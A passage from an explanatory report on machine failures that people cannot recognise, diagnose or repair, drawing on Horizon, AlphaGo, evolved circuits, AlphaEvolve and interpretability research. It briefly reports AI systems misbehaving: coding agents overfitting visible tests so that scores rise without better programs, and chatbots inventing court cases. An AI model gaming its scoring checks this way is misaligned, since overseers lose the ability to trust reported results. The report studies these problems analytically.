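# Incomprehensible failures: the risk from machine decisions that people cannot evaluate

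## What an incomprehensible failure is

An incomprehensible failure is a machine failure that the people responsible for the machine cannot recognise, explain or reliably repair in the time that matters, even with full access to the system. The term is part of an argument about artificial intelligence, which holds that as machines come to produce their own procedures, people lose the ability to judge the results, and some failures and their repairs become impossible for anyone responsible to understand. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had already given a chapter of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* to "incomprehensible programs", according to the magazine Eurozine. Teams had written those programs by hand over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time the programs came into use. Many systems now follow procedures that no person wrote.

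### How a machine comes by a procedure that nobody wrote

In the first generation of AI, people wrote the rules. A bank's program might refuse anyone whose debts exceeded half their income, and a rejected applicant could ask to see the rule. Leventi-Peetz, Östreich and colleagues (2021) note in *Scope and Sense of Explainability for AI-Systems* that explaining such a system's decision simply meant showing the rules that had led to it.

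Training works differently. Engineers supply data (say, a few million old loans, with a record of who repaid), a set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a score that measures how far the system's predictions fall from what really happened. Suppose there are only two parameters. The program multiplies an applicant's income by one number and her debts by the other, adds the results, and treats a high total as a prediction that she will repay. The numbers start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. The program compares them with the record, computes the error, and works out for each number whether a slightly higher value would make the error larger or smaller. Then it moves the number a little in the direction that helps:

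new value = old value − step size × (rate at which the error grows as the value grows)

It repeats this, many times over, for the whole pile of loans. Engineers call the method gradient descent.

Anyone can see what a machine with two parameters has learned. If the parameter for debts is negative, debts count against the applicant. A modern neural network has millions or billions of parameters in layers, each layer working on the output of the one before, and usually no single parameter stands for debts. People wrote the rule for adjusting the parameters, but not the decision rule that the adjusted parameters together form. Leventi-Peetz and colleagues think this decision rule is practically impossible to trace, even though the learning process is deterministic. A system is called opaque to a person who cannot follow its route from input to output, though philosophers have defined opacity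 more finely.

In *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them*, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan (2015) wrote that we understand each step these machines take because we programmed them, but the machines take billions of steps, and their behaviour is not evident from the program. They also used loans as an example. A refused customer asks what she should change to do better next year, and an executive asks whether a system that does well in the United Kingdom will also do well in Brazil. They thought neither could expect a good answer. But both questions could go unanswered even if every decision the bank made was sound. Opacity is a condition of a system, and it becomes an incomprehensible failure only when something goes wrong.

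### Recognition, diagnosis, repair

When something goes wrong, people have to recognize the failure, find its cause, and judge whether a fix will keep working. The failure is incomprehensible if they lack any one of these abilities. People who have one of them often have the others, but not always.

A person relying on a machine's answer may not recognise that it is wrong. In 2023 a New York attorney filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) blames his review process, which produced no signal that would distinguish a real case name from an invented one. Once someone suspected a problem, it was easy to look up the cases, find that they did not exist and strike them out. Failures that users miss in this way seem to be common. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations between people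 and chatbots and found that in 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. When they replaced the original answers, from 2024-era models, with answers from three current models, failures became much rarer, but the vast majority of those that remained were still classed as invisible. The 79% may include users who noticed a bad answer and just left. The failures could also be recognised, since the analysis identified them from the logs, even when the person relying on the answer missed them.

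People can notice an error and correct it without finding its cause. The High Court (2019) reconstructed one such case in Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software. Some postmasters ran a main branch together with a small outreach branch, such as a van or a village hall open for half a day a week. When they moved cash between the two, a log-out routine sometimes failed to close an earlier log-on routine. The delivery screen stayed up, and every further press of Enter recorded the transfer again. At Dalmellington in October 2015, a transfer of £8,000 was recorded as £32,000. Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, searched the records and found 112 possible occurrences over five years. In 108 of them, the Post Office or the postmaster had corrected the accounts at the time, yet neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office knew before late 2015 that there was a bug.

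A rollback is a clearer example of the same gap. When a new model misbehaves, engineers can restore last month's version and be fairly confident that the problem will stop, even if they have no idea what caused it. This is the mildest case that fits the definition, and it stays mild only as long as there is a good older version to restore.

Some failures persist even though everybody can see them. *AI Knows What's Wrong But Cannot Fix It* (2026) reports a medical test conversation in which a chatbot kept listing alternative diagnoses after the patient's improvement on an antifungal drug had already settled the question. When corrected, the chatbot described its mistake accurately, then repeated it with more caveats. The same pattern appeared in all the systems tested. A doctor in that conversation could still ignore the chatbot and treat the fungal infection. Ordinary software has a similar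 problem. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists faults in Horizon that earlier fixes had introduced.

Researchers who build AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) have begun to draw similar distinctions. *Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, sorts failures by whether any agent in the loop can see them and whether any mechanism can fix them. It ranks failures that are both invisible and unfixable as the most dangerous. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) recommends reporting separately how well a system detects failures, locates their source and repairs them, because good performance at finding causes may otherwise hide weak detection or a repair that breaks something else.

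It is less clear what would count as a successful diagnosis for a trained system than in the Dalmellington case, where a particular routine failed to close. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that investigators classify an agent's "cognitive errors", such as overlooking a critical input, but acknowledges that these categories supply only hypotheses about the cause. It may well be true that the agent overlooked the input, but an engineer would still not know what to change.

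### Who cannot understand it, and for how long

People who call a failure incomprehensible may be making claims of very different strength. They may mean that no one could ever understand it, with any amount of time and any tools. It is hard to see what evidence could establish a claim about everyone who will ever live.

Calling a failure incomprehensible may mean that nobody can understand it in the time available, which depends on how fast the harm arrives. When a self-driving car veers off the road, people have only seconds. A postmaster with an unexplained shortfall in Horizon had until the end of the trading period, which lasted four or five weeks. He could not start the next period until he had paid the shortfall or agreed to settle it centrally.

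People may also call a failure incomprehensible when the person in charge cannot understand it but someone else could. For example, a hospital manager may be unable to judge a program that reads scans, while a radiologist at the same hospital could do so easily. The remedy may be simply to ask the radiologist.

This report deliberately uses a broad definition of an incomprehensible failure. It requires only that the people responsible cannot cope with the failure before the harm is done, so a failure still counts if a qualified outsider arrives too late to help. But even extensive evidence that managers cannot cope with a failure does not show that no human could understand it. The two problems call for different responses, because an organization can address the first by hiring people with the right expertise.

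### What it is not

Unpredictability and incomprehensibility are different properties, though a system can have both. A roulette wheel is unpredictable, but people understand why. A lending model might predictably reject the same kind of reliable applicant without anyone at the bank being able to say why or even noticing the mistake. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) is mostly about the gap between how AI systems behave and how people expect them to behave, but its goal of making failures easier to detect and interpret, as well as less frequent, also applies here.

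A simple error is also different from an incomprehensible failure. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare retroactively, but the airline had no such policy. According to *Evaluation Blindness*, no component of the system checked the answer against the airline's actual policies. Anyone who had checked would have seen the mistake and how to fix it within a minute.

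In cases of secrecy or deliberate deception, some people understand the failure but withhold what they know, and in deception they also say something false about it. Both can stop the public or a court from recognising what has gone wrong, but once someone opens the files or exposes the lie, ordinary experts can explain the failure. The sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", which arise from interactions within complex and tightly coupled systems, are more like incomprehensible failures because operators may not understand what is happening at the time. Even so, investigators can sometimes explain such an accident afterwards.

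### Three hard cases

Horizon, the software that the Post Office began installing in its branches in about September 1999, at first looks like a clear example of an incomprehensible failure. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), it sometimes showed losses that had never happened, and the Post Office relied on its figures to prosecute the people who ran the branches. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of them, and the Post Office held many thousands liable for money that was never missing. By the end of September 2026, more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.7 billion in redress, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

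But people could understand these faults, and some did. The inquiry found that Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could produce false data, and that senior Post Office staff knew or should have known it too, while the organisation "maintained the fiction" that the data was always accurate. (The inquiry left the detailed evidence about the Post Office's knowledge for a later volume; Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest date for the final report.) The High Court's findings also support this. A Fujitsu employee wrote in 2006 that one fault, the Callendar Square bug, had "been around for years" and was affecting branches most weeks. As far as the judge could tell, nobody had told the postmasters. Another bug made year-old figures reappear in branch accounts, and left one branch with a false loss of £9,799.88.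 The two worst-hit branches complained to the Post Office, which wrote the sums off and did not ask Fujitsu to look further, so the error came back the following year. A branch finally reached Fujitsu on 25 February 2013, and engineers had found the root cause by 28 February.

Three days is well within a trading period. Horizon was a failure of honesty and curiosity. The postmasters were baffled because they lacked access, and the definition excludes failures that people can't understand for that reason.

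The Dalmellington bug is a harder case, because people with full access did not recognise it for five years. An expert witness, Dr Worden, had argued that software errors would occur so often, and across so many branches, that the Post Office would soon suspect them. He turned out to be wrong, and the judge called his argument supposition, since some of the bugs appeared only under a rare combination of circumstances. But the delay does not show that people could not have understood the bug. Once somebody investigated, the explanation fitted in a paragraph and a fix followed within about three months. The Horizon record shows only that the system's known faults were comprehensible, since a court can list only the bugs that someone eventually found.

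Suppose a random hardware fault, such as a stray particle flipping one bit in a computer's memory, makes an account balance wrong. Very likely nobody will ever establish that this happened, so in a strict sense the diagnosis fails. But it would be strange to call the failure incomprehensible, because engineers know this kind of fault, can estimate how often it occurs, and can buy memory that detects and corrects it. Diagnosis therefore has to mean finding the cause at a level where people can act on it, which doesn't require a complete history of the individual event.

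In the remaining case, a machine's decision baffled people but was not a failure. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Google DeepMind explains that the program combined a network that selected moves with another that predicted the winner. The company's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), describes in *From games to biology and beyond* how AlphaGo first learned plausible moves from human experts' games and then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Nobody wrote its strategy. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, its 37th move was so odd that professional commentators initially thought it was a mistake. One of them, Michael Redmond, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently assuming that somebody had entered the move wrongly.

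Move 37 was a good move, but probably less remarkable than its reputation suggests. Hassabis calls it decisive. The main developer of KataGo, a stronger and more recent Go program, says in *What was so great about Move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that modern programs' estimates of either side's prospects change little around that point, and that they rate other moves about equally good. A recent KataGo network gives the move roughly 25% of its weight before any calculation. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one exchange first and then played the move.

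The developer doubts that anyone can usefully explain move 37 in words, because it rests on a feel for how the whole board will develop over the next 50 to 100 moves. Professionals may now have some of that feel, mainly from practising with the machines. Another contributor, an average amateur, admits that players like him dropped certain openings because they were told these were now bad, and that they lack the skill to see why. Move 37 was not an incomprehensible failure, since nothing failed, but for a few minutes some of the best-informed people in the world could not tell whether it was a strong move or a blunder. A similar move that really was a blunder would presumably have looked the same to them.

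In Go the uncertainty did not last, because the rules determine who has won. A precise statement of what a result must satisfy, such as those rules, is called a specification. Checking a result against it is called verification, and the checker can do this without understanding how the machine reached the result. Interpretability research studies a trained network's internals to try to work out how it produces its outputs. When people can neither understand the internals nor rely on a specification that captures what they want, they need another way to judge the work. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided, for instance by giving the human judge an AI assistant that looks for mistakes.

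## The argument and its origins

Whether people can supervise work that they could not do themselves is one step in a longer argument. Writers have supplied parts of it since at least 1909, though none of those below set out every step. It has five premises, and two conclusions along the way:

1. Machines increasingly produce their own procedures, instead of following rules that people wrote.
2. To judge a machine's result, people need an understanding of the procedure, an independent check on the result, or enough expertise of their own to tell a good result from a bad one.
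3. As machines improve and people practise less, human expertise falls behind the work that people have to judge. Some failures will therefore go unrecognised or undiagnosed.
4. Machines will also come to make the repairs, and people will have the same trouble judging a repair as they had judging the original result. Errors can therefore persist and compound.
5. A risk that disables its own correction differs in kind from other risks.

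The third step has a gap. People who have lost their expertise can still judge a result if they understand the procedure or have an independent check, so the conclusion follows only for work where they have neither. For example, a bank learns within a few years whether a borrower has repaid, but a government that adopts a machine's thirty-year plan for its water supply may not know for decades whether the plan was good, and may never know whether another would have been better. The argument probably depends more on how much work resembles the water plan than on anything else in the first three premises.

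### What would refute each step

Premise 1 is an empirical claim about how people build machines, and neural networks already fit it. It would fail if engineers went back to writing the rules, or if models simple enough to read turned out to do the important jobs just as well. But the procedures also have to be unreadable. If researchers could reliably translate a trained network into rules that a person can follow, machines would still be producing their own procedures, and people would understand them anyway. (The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that people will never be able to fully explain or comprehend some decisions of advanced systems.)

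Premise 2 is a conceptual claim that the list of resources is complete, so one further example would refute it. A good track record depends on independent checks, so it doesn't add to the list. People trust a weather forecaster without understanding her models, but they have her record only because they could check each forecast by looking out of the window the next day. A second machine's opinion doesn't extend the list either, because people then need some reason to trust the second machine. The premise is probably true, but partly because "independent check" covers so much, and the more things count as a check, the less it matters that people lose their expertise.

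Premise 3 makes two empirical claims, that machines take on work beyond what their overseers can judge and that the overseers get worse because they stop practising. Researchers could refute the second claim by testing people without the machine, before and after years of using it, and finding no decline. Go is a partial counterexample, because professionals seem to have learned from the programs that beat them.

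Some failures may go unrecognised when people can't evaluate a machine's decisions, but not necessarily more than before. Suppose a machine makes 100 serious errors a year and its operators catch 90, so that 10 get through. Its successor makes only 8, but on problems so hard that the operators catch none. Fewer errors now get through, even though the operators can no longer judge the machine's decisions. To argue that the successor is worse, one would have to show that its 8 errors do more harm than the earlier 10, or that they last longer.

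Premise 4 is meant to show that they last longer. Whether machines will do most of the repairs is an empirical question, and some repairs, such as a rollback, are easier to judge than the original work. It also helps to separate persisting from compounding. A fault persists if nobody notices it. For faults to compound, the repairs have to create new ones. If each repair introduces *r* new faults on average, and each of those gets a repair in turn, one original fault leads to

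1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

repairs in total, as long as *r* is below 1. With *r* at 0.2 that is 1.25 repairs, and with *r* at 0.9 it is 10. Once *r* reaches 1, the expected total has no limit. Evidence that machine repairs rarely break anything else would therefore refute the claim that errors compound. It would not touch the claim that they persist.

Premise 5 is also conceptual, and it depends on what counts as a difference in kind. Someone could accept the earlier premises and still say that the risk is an ordinary one that takes longer to correct.

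### The repair system that needed repair

The idea that the means of repair might fail along with everything else is older than the computer. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in single rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their light, air, food and music. The Machine's procedures came from human "master brains", who left full directions but are now dead. Each of their successors has mastered only a portion of the directions, and nobody understands the whole.

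Vashti, a lecturer, hears gasping noises in the music and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to fix the fault shortly. When she threatens to complain to the Central Committee, she learns that those complaints also go through the Mending Apparatus committee. In time she stops minding the noise and hears it as part of the melody. People get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater in the same way. They protest again when their beds fail to appear, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. A famous lecturer advises everyone to wait patiently until it works again. Eventually the whole Machine stops, and the people inside it die.

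People can stop recognising a failure simply because they have lived with it for long enough, and expertise might not protect them. The numbered premises leave out this possibility, which Forster's story illustrates but doesn't prove. Vashti hears the noise in the music and is furious at first, but then she lowers her standard for how music should sound. When her son Kuno reads the signs correctly and tells her that the Machine is stopping, she laughs at him.

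### Understanding that comes too late

Half a century later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, applied a similar worry to machines that learn. His main example was checkers. A simple program scored each possible move by weighting factors that people had chosen, such as the number of pieces and their mobility. A learning program also stopped from time to time to go back over the record of past games and set the weights to those that best matched the games won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener thought that the designers and operators of such machines lacked an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machines reached their conclusions.

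Wiener wrote that people may well be able, in principle, to understand any machine's behaviour sooner or later. But they might not understand it until years or generations after the machine had finished its task, when criticism would be useless. An off switch doesn't help someone who doesn't know that he should press it. Wiener compared such a person to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he can't sense the position of his body. He also imagined the owner of an automatic bottle factory running at maximum output, who goes bankrupt with a vast stock of bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

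Wiener also worried that people would give the machine the wrong goal. If engineers trained a machine on war games whose rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, it might win on points at the cost of national survival. This is a fault in the specification, and it could do just as much harm even if everybody understood the machine's procedure.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. He said any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel was right that his program had no will of its own, but this doesn't answer Wiener, whose article opened by denying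 that people can always intervene in a machine just because people made it. Samuel could have specified every rule by which the program's weights changed and still not known, during a game, why it chose a particular move.

The AI researcher Marvin Minsky raised a different objection to this kind of reply in 1967, as Eurozine recounts. He argued that once several people are writing one program from separate terminals, and none of them understands all of it, it makes little sense to say that the machine only does what its programmer told it to do, because there is no single programmer.

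Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears about automation largely unjustified, and described the older Wiener as almost paranoid. He also pointed out that Wiener had made the opposite mistake in 1952, when he assumed that computers would always be severely limited. Samuel's view was a reasonable judgment of the computers of 1981, but most of them ran rules that people had written, so their good record is weak evidence about machines that learn.

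### Programs that nobody dares to change

By 1976, Weizenbaum thought that what Wiener had described as a possibility had already happened without learning machines, because ordinary programs had become indispensable and their users no longer understood them. In the passages that Eurozine quotes, he argued that nobody can know the criteria on which such a program decides. He also thought it unsafe to change those criteria, because a substantial change to a system that people don't understand is very likely to stop it working, perhaps for good. He concluded that such systems "can therefore only grow".

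This is an early form of premise 4, although Weizenbaum feared that people would be unable to repair the machines and did not consider machines that repair one another. He also overstated the point. Fujitsu's engineers continued to fix faults in Horizon, and while some of the fixes introduced new faults, the system kept running.

Weizenbaum also considered fairly small programs incomprehensible. In 1987 he said that nobody could properly comprehend programs like Globus, a simulation of the world economy with about 10,000 lines of code. By 2013 the average iPhone app was about five times as long. The essay in Eurozine defends him by arguing that 10,000 lines, or even one, can be impenetrable. It also describes a telescope in St Andrews, more than fifty years old, that depends heavily on one retired computer scientist, who taught himself the historical layers of its technology in his spare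 time. While the scientist is available, somebody can probably explain the telescope's faults. Weizenbaum's problem begins when the scientist is no longer available, and the university could have avoided it by training a second person.

People who cannot understand a system and cannot do without it have to take it on trust. This is the central thesis of Rosenberg and Weizenbaum's *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*.

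### Three questions about a loan

Good documentation and a loyal team of programmers would not be enough to make a trained system understandable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan thought such systems were perhaps the first machines people had built without understanding them, a claim Weizenbaum would surely have disputed. They also imagined a data scientist at the bank who asks what further information about borrowers would make the lending algorithm more accurate. Her instinct is to collect whatever she would find useful herself, but this is a poor guide because the algorithm works differently from her own reasoning and already outperforms her.

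The argument may slightly overstate how stuck these people are. The executive could run the algorithm on old Brazilian loans and count the mistakes. The data scientist could add a variable and see whether the predictions improve. Both are independent checks that require no understanding of the algorithm's reasoning. The customer is worse off because she wants a reason she can act on, which a count of mistakes won't give her.

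The two authors worried most that an algorithm would be used outside what they called its comfort zone. An algorithm trained on millions of small consumer loans, all recorded in the same format, does very well on similar loans. If the bank instead gives it the histories of a few thousand complicated businesses, it soon starts to make bad predictions. Nobody can say exactly where the comfort zone ends, so it is hard to know when the algorithm has left it. This worry is about machines that lack the intelligence for the decisions people give them. Evidence of this problem does not support Premise 3, which concerns machines so capable that their overseers can no longer judge them.

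Kleinberg and Mullainathan were also more hopeful than the full argument allows. They saw growing interest in algorithms that their creators could understand. They also thought that even if people never followed the machines step by step, they might still manage by developing a robust sense of when to trust them and where to use them, as one intelligent being does with another. Expertise in the machine could then make up for lost expertise in lending.

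But people acquire that sense by finding out which of the machine's answers were right. With loans, they can do this only for the applicants the bank lent to, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Answers first, explanations later

In *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking*, the law and technology scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2019) argued that people should worry even when machines get things right. Most critics of AI had written about machines that go wrong. When people accept an answer that works and put off finding out why, they take on what Zittrain called intellectual debt. *Intellectual Debt*, a longer version, explains that medicine has done this for a long time. Aspirin dates from 1897, but nobody explained how it works until 1995. Modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, went on sale with a leaflet that listed its mechanism as unknown.

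Zittrain modelled the term "intellectual debt" on technical debt, which engineers incur when they patch a system in a hurry instead of redesigning it. In 2012 the Royal Bank of Scotland applied a routine patch to its payment software, and millions of customers could not withdraw money or check their balances. The outage lasted for days while the bank tried to find the fault and replay the transactions in the right order, and one man spent a weekend in jail because he couldn't make bail. A bank can at least pay someone to work out how its old code fits together. Zittrain thought that with machine learning there was usually nobody who knew the answer, and that its use was spreading this kind of debt from drug discovery to a seemingly unlimited number of other fields.

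He was concerned partly because people who don't know why a system works can't easily predict how it will handle unusual cases. In 2017 researchers at MIT painted a 3D-printed turtle so that Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle from every angle, though people still saw a turtle. This failure was easy to recognise because anyone can tell a turtle from a rifle.

Doctors could prescribe aspirin for almost a century without knowing how it worked because they could see whether their patients felt better. People with intellectual debt lack understanding, but they still have their expertise and independent ways to check results. The debt becomes more dangerous when people also come to depend on the machines. Zittrain expected that to happen. In a passage that Slashdot quotes, he pictured people relying on "digital concierges" to tell them what to do and when.

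### Handing over decisions

Dependence on machines is the main theme of *Techistentialism*, an essay that the futurist Roger Spitz adapted from his book and published with the Association of Professional Futurists in January 2024. He calls the danger "superstupidity", which includes trusting machines too much and substituting AI for one's own understanding. He thinks that people lose skills when they delegate decisions to algorithms, that reliance may slip into dependence, and that someone could then make a serious, perhaps irreversible mistake that nobody detects. For this to happen, machines only have to become better than people at handling complex systems, which does not require human-level intelligence.

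Wiener had made a related point in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, where he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". But he was complaining about people who do not think about what machines can and cannot do, while Spitz is concerned with people who have lost a skill.

Spitz comes closest of these writers to the full argument, because he connects incomprehensible systems with lost skills and undetected mistakes. But he measures none of these, and he asks how easily a mistake might go undetected without trying to answer. He also doesn't discuss who would make the repairs. An updated version, Spitz (2026), repeats most of the text and adds no evidence. As a remedy, both versions propose lifelong education that encourages curiosity and critical thinking. That might well slow the loss of skill, but it would not help with work that is too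 hard for even the best-trained people to judge.

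## Procedures nobody wrote, and how far they can be read

In the mid-1990s a computer at the University of Sussex produced an electronic circuit that did its job almost perfectly but that nobody could fully explain. The circuit is an early example of premise 1, that machines increasingly produce their own procedures, and it is easy to examine because it had at most a hundred working parts.

### A circuit without a designer

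*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and at 0 for the other. This is trivial with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson did not allow one. The circuit could use only 100 logic cells in one corner of a reconfigurable chip. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the waves the circuit had to time, and many people thought the task was impossible.

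A string of 1,800 bits fixed what each cell did and which neighbours it listened to, which allows about 10⁵⁴² different settings. Thompson started with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip, fed it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it by roughly this rule:

score = | average output during 1 kHz − average output during 10 kHz |

Thompson had to calibrate the two averages so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would score zero. Without that correction, the search got stuck on such circuits. The computer passed the best string unchanged into the next generation. To make the other 49, it picked parents with a bias towards high scores, often spliced two strings together, and flipped two or three bits at random. Thompson worked on something else for the two to three weeks the search took. After 220 generations the best circuit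 was still mostly copying its input. After 3,500 its output looked right on the oscilloscope, and by about 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone.

When Thompson examined the winning circuit, he found that only 32 cells mattered. Some had no connected path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case much worse. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The chip's makers had meant each cell to be either on or off, but the search was not bound by that rule and used whatever the transistors did.

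Later analysis showed that the circuit's output responded to the length of each pulse in the wave and settled within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, yet every measurement suggested that the circuit was completely inactive during the pulse. Engineers simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither copy worked. Their best guess was that some unknown stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

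The circuit failed outside the conditions in which it had evolved. Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, and the output became unsteady both times. When he moved the winning design to a different part of the same chip, it lost about 7% of its score, but another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. People could understand these failures much more easily than the procedure itself. Anyone with an oscilloscope could recognise them, and the cause was fairly clear, since heat changes the timing of the components and the circuit had no other clock.

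### Written by a machine, readable by a person

Language models now make the changes that Thompson left to random mutation. In AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, a model rewrites parts of a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the next round starts from the best versions. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that one resulting program, which helps schedule work in Google's data centres, had run for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The company counted the program's "human-readable code" as an advantage because engineers can interpret and debug it. Nobody wrote this program, but people can apparently read it, so it gives premise 1 less support than it seems to.

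AlphaEvolve's best-known result is harder to classify. Multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers the obvious way takes 64 multiplications, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48, even when the entries are complex numbers. It also matched the best known count for 38 of the 54 grid sizes tested and improved it for 14. *ResearchEVO* (2026) objects that no human can explain why the coefficients in the 48-multiplication method are optimal, and calls the data-centre program a "black-box" improvement too. The paper promotes a rival system, and its claim about the data-centre program contradicts the description given by Google DeepMind, which also has an interest in the matter.

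The complaint about the coefficients is partly justified. Anyone with patience can multiply out the formula and confirm that it works, but that doesn't explain why 48 steps are enough. A person can follow every step of a procedure without understanding why it works, as mathematicians know from long proofs, including those that machines now produce.

People also often contribute more to these results than the headlines suggest. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), the researchers already had an optimisation program for the theoretical speed limit of multiplying very large grids of numbers. AlphaEvolve altered that program, ran it for about five hours at a time on a single processor, and kept the changes that gave a better bound. For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues collected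 121 runs of four similar systems and labelled every edit. The most common edit changed a number in the existing code. About 30% of the lines that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had earlier deleted. The winning program was typically only four to six generations away from the starting program, so a person could read through the changes that produced it.

Readable code can still be bad. On ten competitive programming problems, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the winning programs on tests that the systems had not seen during the search. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning they had raised the visible score without improving the program. On one problem, the visible score rose while the score on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 rating points.

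Chip design is another example. AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and the change had to pass a check that the circuit still computed the same function. A year later, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described another of AlphaEvolve's circuits as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the next generation of chips (Google DeepMind, 2026). Engineers may still be able to understand a counterintuitive circuit, and Dean did not say that they couldn't understand this one.

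Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), chip designers at Meta and several universities, write in their position paper *Academia x Industry* that students and designers sometimes cannot explain why an AI-generated solution works. This is an observation from practice, and they give no count. It also doesn't show that the solutions are beyond explanation, since a more experienced designer, or the same one with more time, might explain them easily.

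The same caution applies to the figures that AI companies publish about their own code. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. The share at the leading laboratories has risen a great deal since. These companies sell the tools that write the code, and their figures count the lines a machine wrote. The argument depends on how many lines no employee understands, which is closer to what programmers mean by comprehension debt, and nobody publishes that number.

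### Opaque to whom

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity relative to a person and a time in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is opaque to someone if she does not know, at that time, all the elements of it that are relevant to knowledge. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them. A program that is opaque to a bank manager may therefore become transparent to her if she takes a course. But knowing all the relevant elements is a high standard, and even a pocket calculator is probably opaque to most of its users.

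*Beyond Human* (Fazi, 2020) recounts three causes of opacity that the information scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016. Some systems are opaque because a company or a state keeps them secret, and others because most people cannot read code. Machine learning is also opaque because its calculations over huge numbers of variables don't match the way people reason. Horizon was opaque to the postmasters because of secrecy, and the baffled chip designers may just need more training. Only the third cause could prevent people with both full access and the right expertise from understanding a system.

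Fazi thinks the mismatch is very deep. Her example is a network learning to recognise a handwritten zero. A person sees something like an upright oval, while the network detects patterns of lighter and darker pixels, as grids of numbers, and builds internal representations that no person would have formed. She calls human and machine abstractions incommensurable, meaning that no common standard exists for measuring one against the other. In her view, the machine and the person share no experience that could allow an explanation to carry anything from one to the other. Like the philosophers of science who introduced the term, she grants that comparison is still possible, but she expects it always to be partial.

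She is probably right that networks need not represent the world in human terms, but people may still be able to learn the network's terms. Astronomers understand radio waves very well without ever having seen them. Researchers can test whether people can understand a trained network in the same way by examining its internal workings.

### Reading a network that adds

Researchers trying to read a network's procedures first record the numbers inside it while it processes many inputs. A single unit rarely stands for one thing, because a network can store more features than it has units by letting them overlap. Researchers therefore look for combinations of units that become active together. A common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activity from a few such combinations at a time. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a combination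 and give it a label, such as "French text" or "refusal". The label is a guess until they test it by suppressing or strengthening the combination and watching the output. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a successful test, in which removing one direction in a language model's activity made the model refuse far fewer requests and adding it made the model refuse more.

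Sometimes researchers recover the whole procedure. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers that start again at 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. They examined its internal workings and found that it added the numbers by representing them as rotations around a circle.

The method is easier to follow on an ordinary clock. Take 8 + 7. Each hour is 30° further round from the top, so 8 lies at 240° and 7 at 210°. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle:

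cos 240° = −0.5 and sin 240° = −0.87

cos 210° = −0.87 and sin 210° = −0.5

Two formulas from school trigonometry then give the position of the sum:

cos(240° + 210°) = cos 240° × cos 210° − sin 240° × sin 210° = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

sin(240° + 210°) = sin 240° × cos 210° + cos 240° × sin 210° = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

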